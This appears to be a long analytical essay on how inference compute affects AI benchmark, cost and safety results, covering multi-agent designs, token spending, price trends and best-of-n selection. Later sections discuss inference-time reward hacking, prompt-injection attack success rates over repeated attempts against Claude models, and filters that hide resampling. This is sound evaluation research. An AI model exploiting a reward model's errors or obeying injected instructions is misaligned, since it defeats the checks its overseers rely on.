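Agents can also split a task instead of all answering the same question. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared five multi-agent designs with a single agent on questions that required combining several facts. The single agent had the same total budget of reasoning tokens as each multi-agent design. With 1,000 reasoning tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% over four models and two benchmarks, and the best multi-agent design, debate, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the best multi-agent designs were within one percentage point of the single agent.

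Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect this. Agents write their messages from the context they have read, so a message cannot contain more information about the answer than that context does. An ideal reader of the full context would therefore do at least as well as one who saw only the messages. Real models are not ideal readers, so the argument does not rule out that a team of agents could do better by helping a model find the relevant parts of the context.

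Gemini models also used different amounts of text under the same token limit. A single agent stopped reasoning well before the limit, while several agents working together wrote more. On the harder benchmark, with a limit of 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.9% as a single agent and 47.0% in a debate. Prompting the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%, which closed most of the gap.

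Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested teams on simulated customer service. One agent talked to the customer, a second used the database and a third gave advice on company policy. The researchers limited the tokens the team could write, based on what a single agent normally wrote. They did not count input, because the single agent read 57 tokens for each one it wrote, and a limit on the total would mostly have penalised the team for repeated prompts. (A customer still has to pay for those prompts.)

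The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and type of service that passed the basic validity checks, and tied in the other. In the two combinations where earlier research had predicted a benefit, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a limit, it at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens. But Yang and Shi acknowledge that their team was flawed, because the planning agent never saw the descriptions of the database tools. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against that team than against teams in general.

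Some systems design teams of agents automatically. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them with a majority vote of five samples. The vote usually scored as high or higher, and some of the systems cost ten times as much. One system, AFlow, produced 14 workflows, half of which ran one prompt several times and combined the answers, which is in effect what the baseline does.

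### Where the elaborate method wins

Jwalapuram and colleagues found the largest gain with a team of agents they designed by hand. They tested it on financial problems they had written, which require looking up share prices for several investors and comparing the results. GPT-5 scored 57.0% with a vote among five answers and 96.5% with the team, at a similar cost. Separate agents extracted the prices and did the calculations for each investor, and an ordinary program coordinated the agents and picked the winner. The plain model had no such program, so the gain is evidence for the whole design, not for cooperation between agents alone. GPT-4o, a weaker model, did not benefit from the team.

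Automatic teams also beat the vote on the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, but only with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This result is harder to interpret because the vote always used five samples, regardless of the team's cost. A larger vote at the same cost as the team might have scored as well.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found that the benefit of using a team of agents depends on the task. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, and matched the maximum number of reasoning steps. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator averaged 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, the single agent averaged 56.8% and the teams averaged between 17.0% and 34.6%.

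Kim and colleagues included a control team whose members worked separately and whose results the system joined together. On the financial tasks, this team improved on the single agent by 57%, compared with 81% for the coordinated team, so about 70% of the gain did not require the agents to communicate. Without this control, the whole gain would have seemed to come from coordination.

Teams can also help when a model's context is corrupted. Tran and Kiela replaced some of the words in the context with random ones. The single agent still did better with 30% of the words replaced, but with 70% replaced, a team that worked through the question in steps did clearly better on the same reasoning budget.

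Debate can help most when each agent holds different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, different parts of the evidence for a four-way choice. Debate was right 18.2% of the time, while a vote of 30 separate answers that used almost the same number of tokens was right 1.0% of the time. But random guessing would have scored 25%, and the same model scored 92.5% in a single call with all the evidence, which used one-thirtieth as many tokens as the debate. When one agent can be given all the evidence, the control should also include a single call that does this.

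## Separating a better model from more spending

A newer model often scores higher than its predecessor and also generates far more tokens per answer, so the difference between their published scores mixes the effect of a better model with the effect of extra tokens. To separate the two effects, a tester needs the newer model's score at the token budget the older model used.

### Splitting the gain between two models

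Suppose the older model uses c₁ tokens per question and the newer one uses a larger number, c₂. If S_old and S_new are their scores at a given budget, the gain splits into two parts:

S_new(c₂) − S_old(c₁) = [S_new(c₁) − S_old(c₁)] + [S_new(c₂) − S_new(c₁)]

The first bracket compares the two models at the same budget, so it measures the gain from the better model. The second compares two points on the newer model's curve, so it measures the gain from the extra spending.

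In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord separated the effect of a better model from that of more spending in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He compared the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called Sonnet 3.6, with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained to reason at length. Ord plotted the newer model's scores against tokens on a logarithmic axis, drew a straight line through them, and used the line to estimate the newer model's score at the older model's token count.

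| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice mathematics competition) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the 28-point gain took up to 30 times as many tokens, or about 19 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, doubling the tokens would add about as much as the 6 points from the better model. Ord considers the distinction important because a developer pays for training once, but somebody pays for the extra tokens every time the model answers a question.

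The split depends on which change comes first. In this invented example, the total gain is the same 34 points as on MATH.

| Model | Score with 1,000 tokens | Score with 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 40% | 45% |
| Newer | 46% | 74% |

Ord changed the model first and then the budget, which attributes 6 points of the gain to the model and 28 (82%) to spending. Changing the budget first attributes 29 points to the model and only 5 (15%) to spending, because the older model makes poor use of a larger budget. The 23-point difference comes from the newer model's ability to make use of a long answer, and those points require both the training and the tokens. Ord acknowledges that training taught the model to use longer reasoning, but his method counts the resulting points as spending.

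A buyer who wonders whether spending more on the older model would have done as well needs to see the older model's curve. Ord had only one point for Sonnet 3.6. A tester could extend that point into a curve with repeated attempts and a majority vote, the same control that a new method needs. Some gains will remain under any such control, since McFadyen and colleagues found tasks that older models failed at every budget tested.

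The gain at equal tokens can be negative. In a later essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord points to a METR chart on which OpenAI's o1 outperforms its successors o3 and GPT-5 at small token budgets. Splitting the successors' gain at one of those budgets would attribute more than 100% of it to spending.

### Half, or most of it?

Earlier in 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI studied the same two Claude models in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* and concluded that training and longer reasoning contributed about equally. They measured gains by how many times more training compute a model without reasoning would have needed to reach the same score. They treated the gain from Sonnet 3.6 to Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking off as the effect of training, and the further gain from switching thinking on as the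 effect of longer reasoning. Because these gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain would be a factor of about 3.2 from each.

Even with thinking off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.6. At 19 points per tenfold increase in tokens, the extra tokens alone would add 6 to 9 points on MATH, at least as much as the gain Ord found at equal tokens. Ho and Berg mention the extra tokens as a source of uncertainty, but their estimate counts any gain from them as a gain from training. The two estimates also use different units, so "half" of a gain in equivalent training compute may not be half of a gain in percentage points.

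Ord's correction for token use is an improvement, but his percentages are less exact than they look. They come from one pair of models from one company. Since Sonnet 3.7 used more tokens than Sonnet 3.6 even with thinking off, he had to extend the line below the range of the data. A straight line is least reliable near 0% and 100%, where the real curve has to flatten. If the newer model would score close to zero at the older model's budget, the line falls too low there and understates how much of the gain came from the better model. Ord says this explains part of the 92% on the mock AIME, though the gain from spending remained much larger with every S-shaped curve he fitted. A tester who can run the newer model could avoid extending the line by capping its tokens at c₁ and measuring the score.

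Ord, Ho and Berg all assumed that Anthropic built Sonnet 3.7 on Sonnet 3.6. If Anthropic started from a better model, some of the gain at equal tokens came from that model rather than from reasoning training. That affects how to judge the training method, but the gain at equal tokens would still come from a better model rather than from more spending.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used many more models. They collected benchmark results and prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and fitted

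logit(score) = α + β_t × t + β_p × log(cost)

where t is time, cost is the price of running the benchmark, and logit(y) = ln[y/(1 − y)], which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. They fitted the equation with and without the cost term. If β_t, the yearly improvement, shrinks when cost enters the equation, that part of the improvement went together with higher spending.

The table uses their results for models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

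| Benchmark | Share of gain from more tokens (Ord) | Share of yearly trend associated with higher cost (Gundlach and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 82% | not tested |
| GPQA Diamond | 63% | 48% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 92% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Verified | not tested | 19% |

The gap on the mock AIME is probably so large partly because Ord counted tokens while Gundlach and colleagues counted dollars. When tokens get cheaper, a model can write more of them for the same money. Gundlach's regression then attributes the higher score to the passage of time, while Ord's method attributes it to the extra tokens. Ord also looked at the moment when long reasoning arrived, whereas the regression averages over 19 months. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning raised scores in mathematics and programming without directly raising inference costs.

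The regression shows an association that changes with the choice of models. When the researchers used only the seven record-setting results on GPQA Diamond, adding cost to the regression did not change the yearly trend. With so few points, the regression can hardly separate time from cost. The SWE-bench estimate is based on 13 data points.

### Larger tasks take more work

On a benchmark of fixed questions, extra tokens mean the model is using more compute on the same work. Agents also use more tokens because they complete larger tasks. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that these two causes need separating. People also take eight times as long over an eight-hour job as over a one-hour job, which doesn't mean they have become less efficient.

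Greenblatt therefore compares the model's cost with what a person would cost for the same task:

r = C / (w × h)

where C is the model's cost, h is the number of hours a person would need and w is that person's hourly wage. Suppose a person costs $120 an hour. One model completes one-hour tasks for $3, and its successor completes four-hour tasks for $12. The cost per task has quadrupled, but r is 2.5% in both cases. If the successor needed $96, r would have risen to 20%. Greenblatt reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from a rising r. Such gains run out of room as the model approaches the cost of a person, while a model that does longer tasks at a constant r can go on improving without becoming less competitive.

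Greenblatt expects a model's costs to rise roughly in proportion to task length up to some point, after which further spending helps less and less. A better model moves that point towards longer tasks. Some domains, especially those where checking is easy, may have a wide range beyond that point where more spending still helps. In that range, eight times the compute might double the length of task a model can do, which would quadruple r. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 came at a roughly constant r, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But he drew his charts from made-up data to illustrate the idea, so they aren't evidence that progress went this way.

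His argument is consistent with Ord's split of the Sonnet scores. Both models answered the same questions, so the human cost was the same, and using 30 times the tokens at the same price per token makes r 30 times as large. His argument adds that the level of r matters as well as the trend, since a model that goes from 0.1% of human cost to 3% is still very cheap.

### What agents cost per hour of human work

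In December 2025, Ord tried to measure the trend for agents. He used a METR chart that plots each model's time horizon (the length of task, in hours of human work, that it completes half the time) against the money it is allowed to spend. Dividing the spending by the time horizon gives a kind of hourly wage.

At the most economical point on each model's curve, which Ord calls the sweet spot, Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour and o3 cost $40, compared with $120 for the human engineers. Hourly costs rose steeply as models approached their limits. Grok 4 reached $13 an hour where its curve began to flatten permanently, and o3 reached $350 at its full 1.5-hour horizon. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord took as moderate evidence that part of METR's trend came from unsustainable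 spending.

The highest figures are the least certain. Ord notes that METR seems to have estimated the costs of OpenAI's reasoning models from the price of o1, and that the true costs might be several times lower. He later called the result "weak evidence of a noisy trend" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*.

Such a chart can also mislead if it shows the spending ceiling for each task rather than the average cost of tasks at the horizon. Suppose a model completes two-hour tasks for $2 each, but its horizon reaches two hours partly because it also completes some eight-hour tasks for $20 each. The ceiling then has to be $20. Dividing that by the two-hour horizon gives $10 an hour, although the model costs $1 an hour on the two-hour tasks and $2.50 an hour on the eight-hour ones.

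To decide between Ord and Greenblatt, a tester would need to know how long each task takes a human, and the model's token use, price and result on each attempt, for models released over several years. The tester could then cap every attempt at a fixed share of the human cost, such as 5%, and recalculate the time horizons. If the horizons still grew about as fast as without the cap, rising cost relative to humans could not be the main cause of the trend. Sharply slower growth would justify Ord's worry.

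A commenter on Greenblatt's essay proposes comparing doubling times as a quicker check. If the cost of a task at the horizon doubles every four months and the horizon doubles every six, after a year costs have grown eightfold and task length fourfold, so r has doubled. If both double at the same rate, r stays constant. The check requires cost data for tasks near each model's horizon, because a benchmark's average cost also depends on how many short tasks it contains.

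### The price of a fixed score

A model that costs too much on release may not stay expensive. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's estimates of the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. That price fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games.

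In January 2025, reaching 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's newly released o3-mini (which Roodman and Bye call o3). Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, 725 times less. The price fell much faster than 13-fold a year, partly because prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye report an initial rate of 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold after two years. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up.

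Epoch AI had used the same kind of evidence in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) to answer Ord. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini at high effort in April 2025, and 5 million with GPT-5.2 at low effort that December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold, which is still an annual rate of a little over fivefold.

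Epoch AI cautions that many of the small, cheap models driving these falls in cost learned from the output of larger models, and tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work. The cost of matching a larger model's benchmark score may therefore fall faster than the cost of matching that model's usefulness.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, a slower decline than Roodman and Bye found. For SWE-bench Verified, the 90% confidence interval ranged from a 32-fold yearly fall to a 47% yearly rise. They also tried to isolate technical progress by looking only at openly available models, whose providers compete closely on price, and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This left a decline of about threefold a year. The rest of the price decline can occur without any improvement in the models.

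### Why bills can rise while prices fall

The same researchers found that the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This cost can rise even as the price of inference falls. If the price falls tenfold but the next improvement takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

In this invented market, the best model improves from 60% to 80% in a year.

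| What the buyer wants | Cost per task, first year | Cost per task, second year |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 60% | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| The best score available | $1.00 | $3.00 |

At the same prices, a buyer who is content with a score of 60% saves 90%, while one who always wants the best model pays three times as much as before. A third buyer, who sends 31% of tasks to the new best model and the rest to the cheap one, still pays an average of $1.00 per task.

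Whether real buyers now pay less per completed task is an open question. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tried to answer it with an index that adjusts prices for quality, much as statistical offices do for computers. Zhu estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores, then measured how the listed price per token changed for a given capability. That adjusted price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% confidence interval 10% to 59%), but did not fall in the last seven months. The average listed price rose slightly over the whole period, so buyers gained because newer models offered more for a similar price per token.

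A per-token index misses any change in how many tokens a task takes, so Zhu also calculated prices per completed task. An early version of the paper reported a result for these prices, but Zhu withdrew that result in November 2026 because the data could not support it. Depending on the method and months covered, the central estimate ranges from a 44% yearly fall to a yearly rise of about 120%, and every interval includes zero. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. The results therefore do not show whether the price per task is still falling.

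They also don't contradict the 13-fold figure. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model and setting that reaches a given score, and Zhu's data on cost per task cover only 14 of the 87 models that set those lowest prices. The average buyer may use quite different models.

*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a set of 150 questions about analog circuits, is a small example of both trends. On questions that models answered with full credit both before 2026 and since July 2026, the median cost of a full-credit answer fell from 5.2 cents to 3.9 cents because cheaper models became able to answer them. Within each question, however, the cost of a full-credit answer rose because answer length grew faster than token prices fell. Over the same period, the cost of reaching a given overall score fell sharply. The highest scores are still expensive. A score of about 88% costs less than $3 for the whole set and 95%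 costs about $8, but the last 3.5 points cost another $20.

### Price per token and number of tokens

When a newer model matches an older one for less money, the saving can come from cheaper tokens or fewer tokens. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, matching the company's earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

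A buyer with tasks like those in the index would save 85% by using Sol, but this is weak evidence that Sol uses fewer tokens. Sol's list prices for ordinary input and output are a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's, and its price for cached input is a tenth. If Sol had used as many tokens of each type as GPT-6 Astra, it would have cost between 10% and 20% as much, so the difference in price could account for the whole saving.

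Earlier Sol models show how the two causes can combine. Artificial Analysis' September 2026 report on GPT-6.1 Sol gives a cost per task of $1.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $1.05 for GPT-6 Sol and $0.72 for GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI halved the list price between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, which explains almost all of the first drop. GPT-6.1 Sol had the same output price as GPT-6 Sol and produced 10% to 30% more output tokens, yet it cost 31% less per task and scored 4 points higher, so the saving must have come from input. OpenAI had halved the price of cached input, and the model may also have used fewer input tokens.

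A reader who counted only output tokens would have concluded that GPT-6.1 Sol was more expensive to run. Dollar costs alone would not have shown whether OpenAI had built a more economical model or cut its prices.

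## Alignment gains that come from extra sampling

Extra inference can also make a model look better aligned, meaning that its answers fit better with what people want. The usual method is best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and a second model, called a reward model, picks the one it scores highest. The reward model is trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Best-of-n doesn't change the first model's weights, so anyone who takes that model's first answer gets the old behaviour. A result obtained with best-of-n therefore measures the model, the reward model and n together.

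### What the win rate measures

Researchers often report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the new system's answer beats one from the original model. For best-of-n, the win rate under the reward model follows from counting. Draw n + 1 answers from the original model, give n of them to best-of-n and keep one as the single sample. All n + 1 answers come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have the highest reward. Best-of-n loses only if the single sample is the highest, which gives

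win rate = n / (n + 1)

| n | Win rate | Bound on the shift in outputs (nats, explained below) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |
| 256 | 99.6% | 4.55 |

With n = 16, the system writes about 16 times as much text, and the reward model has to read all of it.

This derivation holds even if the reward model is bad. If it gave each possible answer a random score, best-of-16 would still win 94% of comparisons under those scores, while people would prefer its answers half the time. A win rate measured with the same reward model used to pick the answers is therefore no evidence of better alignment.

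Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the win rate of best-of-n sampling against the base model is at most n/(n + 1). It can be lower because ties count as half a win. If the base model gives only two possible answers to a prompt, each half the time, the win rate cannot exceed 75%, however large n is.

### How far selection moves the outputs

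Researchers also measure how much a method changes a model's outputs, since a small change suggests that the model keeps its other abilities. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, expressed in nats. It is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the method makes each answer, averaged over the answers the system returns.

For best-of-n, let u be an answer's rank by reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of n samples has density n × u^(n−1), which is also how many times likelier selection makes an answer of rank u. The average of ln u over the selected answers is −1/n, so the divergence is

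ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 1.84 nats.

Many researchers treated the formula as exact, including Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound, because the derivation assumes that the model never gives the same answer twice. In the example with two answers, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to repeat an answer within n samples. It can be far too high when the model usually gives the same answer, as it would if asked for the capital of France.

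The correction makes best-of-n look better, because earlier plots of win rate against divergence overstated how far the outputs had moved. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) adopts the correction by using the formula as a bound.

A method can exploit the reward model's errors even when its outputs have a small KL divergence from the original model's. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the outputs much further than best-of-n did for a similar change in reward, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard two methods optimise.

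### Over-optimising the reward model

Best-of-n picks the answer that the reward model scores highest, even when that score is wrong. With more samples, the top answer is more likely to be one that the reward model overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

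Gao and colleagues measured the effect with an artificial stand-in for people, because human labels are expensive. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judges. The researchers trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices, selected answers with one of these and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the smaller model's own score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

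R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If the gold score peaked at n = 16, best-of-n would be no better than a single sample at about n = 4,200.

The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. But the gold scores come from a model rather than a person, so the experiment is better evidence that scores rise and then fall than it is of where human approval would peak.

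Tasks with known answers can be scored without a stand-in. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per question from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and used a small reward model to choose among them. Accuracy on school mathematics peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. On a set of varied reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. When the researchers also lowered the scores of answers that were unusual for the reward model, accuracy on school mathematics peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 samples.

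The decline depends heavily on the reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used four reward models to choose among 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. Accuracy on the same school mathematics problems was 5.6% lower than with a single answer when they used the smallest reward model, and 13.1% higher when they used the largest. Readers therefore cannot tell from the number of samples alone whether selection helped.

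Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, true quality has at most one turning point as n grows. It may also rise throughout or fall from the start. A tester can therefore search for the best n, but needs an independent measure of quality to do so, and should search on different prompts from those used for the final score.

### What independent judges find

Selecting one answer from several samples can bring large gains, even when a different model grades the result. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had one of two language models choose among 4 to 40 answers to medical and scientific questions. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the chosen answer. The chosen answers scored higher than a single answer in all 32 settings, and the average gain rose from 7.8 points with 4 samples to 17.2 with 40. The gain came from selection,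 since the average quality of the samples hardly changed.

These conditions were favourable because the selecting models marked answers against a list of criteria written for each question, which an ordinary user would not have. One of the selecting models, GPT-OSS-20B, also comes from the same family as the grader and may miss the same faults.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reported a much smaller gain. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Choosing the answer with the highest score captured only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have brought. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but much of that came from agreement about which prompts tended to have good answers. Among answers to the same prompt, the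 correlation was 0.27.

Ties were part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. In a separate test with pairs of answers, asking which was better raised the captured share from 21% to 61%. That test included some very easy pairs, and Landesberg cautions that the benefit did not always carry over to choosing among four answers.

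Selection can also inflate the judge's own score. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), AI judges chose among 16 programs per problem, and unit tests checked the results. Some judges rated the chosen programs well above what the tests supported. Llama and Mistral judges rejected too many programs under strict instructions but strongly inflated their ratings under lenient ones.

Benchmarks of reward models can help a tester choose one. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between their benchmark scores and their best-of-n results. The correlation was lower for following precise instructions and for recalling obscure facts, so a tester should still check the reward model on the intended task.

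### Building the selection into the weights

A developer can answer the objection about cost by training the model to give the selected answers directly. The developer then pays for the sampling and training once, and users pay for only one answer per use. If the sampling and training cost as much as generating 3 million answers, this approach becomes cheaper than best-of-16 after 200,000 uses, since each use saves 15 answers.

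Beirami and colleagues note that Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 partly on best-of-n outputs. *BOND* (2024) trains a model to match the whole distribution of best-of-n answers. Bad answers are extremely rare in that distribution. If a model gives its worst answer 10% of the time, best-of-16 returns it only when all 16 samples are that answer, with probability 10^−16.

One round of such training can at best match best-of-n from the original model, according to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026). Repeating the process, with new samples from the trained model each time, can exceed that level. Reinforcement learning can also build in the preference, and it peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

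*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) compared fine-tuning a small Llama model for safety with using best-of-n selection that penalized harmful answers. Best-of-n was more helpful than one of the fine-tuned models and about as harmless when learned models scored the answers. When a GPT model rated the answers instead, the fine-tuned models had the better balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

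These results support the reply, but training on selected outputs also copies the reward model's mistakes. The trained model needs its own test with one answer per prompt, scored by something other than the reward model that selected its training data.

Some developers train a model specifically for best-of-n sampling. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) found that this gave higher best-of-n accuracy on competition mathematics than fine-tuning on the best of 16 samples did. The model must still generate n samples for each prompt. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) explains that such training does not penalise n − 1 bad answers as long as one is good, so the model's first answer may be much worse than its best-of-n score suggests.

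### Failure rates over many attempts

Repeated attempts help a developer who can choose the best answer, but they also help an attacker who needs only one failure. If a model fails a safety test 0.5% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 200 attempts is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

Halving the failure rate to 0.25% still leaves 39%. Keeping the chance below 5% would take a failure rate of about 0.026% per attempt.

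Some developers publish both kinds of figure for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests. The last column extrapolates from the single-attempt rate, assuming that every attempt has the same, independent chance of success.

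| Model and test | Attempts | Reported success rate of attacks | Implied by the single-attempt rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% | |
| | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | |
| | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |

The reported rates rise more slowly than the calculation implies, probably because attacks and targets vary in difficulty, as benchmark tasks do. This variation makes a figure that assumes independent attempts too high. Such a figure can also be too low, because an attacker may learn from earlier failures. A tester who needs the rate over 200 attempts therefore has to make 200 attempts rather than calculate it from fewer.

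The environment affected attack success even more than the number of attempts did, so an average across environments would have been misleading. In a restricted coding environment, attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. For computer use, the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Most developers did not publish multi-attempt figures in mid-2026. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and at 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and VentureBeat found no multi-attempt figures from Google or Meta. A single score is not comparable with a 200-attempt rate.

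### Whether longer reasoning makes a model safer

The Opus 4.6 figures for computer use come from runs with extended thinking on, so they do not show whether the thinking helped. Testing that requires running the same attacks at several reasoning budgets.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), OpenAI researchers gave o1-preview and o1-mini more compute for reasoning, without training them against the attacks being tested. Attacks generally succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. Important exceptions included requests where the rules left it unclear whether the model should answer.

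*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found a similar benefit in smaller, openly available models, but only when attackers could not access the reasoning. When they could, longer reasoning made the models less robust. The effect of a higher effort setting therefore depends on the type of request and on who can read or influence the reasoning, and a gain on one safety test may not appear on another.

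### Filters, instructions and resampling

A safety rate can also change with the software around the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt, the text a service puts before each conversation, made the model handle harmful requests better on claude.ai than through developer access without a system prompt. Anthropic found the same for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

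Filters can hide resampling. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 2% of the time, and a filter catches 90% of these and has the model try again until an answer passes. If the filter never rejects a good answer, the user sees a harmful one about 0.2% of the time, and the system generates only 1.02 answers per request on average. On a request that draws a harmful answer 90% of the time, the same system still returns a harmful answer 47% of the time and generates more than five answers on average. An average over ordinary requests would greatly understate both the compute used and the risk of harm on requests like this.

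Anyone publishing an alignment or safety score should therefore disclose:

- the effort setting or reasoning budget
- the system prompt and any filters, with results with and without them
- any resampling, including n, the rule for choosing an answer and the average number of answers generated
- the number of attempts allowed per test case, with the failure rate for one attempt and for many
- who or what judged the final answers, and whether the same judge helped to select them.

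## Setting the budget for safety tests

Before a new model's release, developers and government institutes test whether it could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon. A high score can lead the developer to add safeguards or delay the release. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may have stopped too early. Someone who wants to misuse the model can use more compute than the tester did.

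The number of attempts matters as well as their length. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview completed one simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, a tester who made only three attempts would see all of them fail about a third of the time. Five failures in a row are consistent with a success rate as high as 45% per attempt, at 95% confidence.

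### Cyber results at larger budgets

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published a study of whether tests run with the usual limits understate what models can do. They tested models released before and during November 2025 on private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models made good use of 10 to 50 times the typical budget. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. If these were the 71 tasks that McFadyen and colleagues later reused, 8% is about six tasks.

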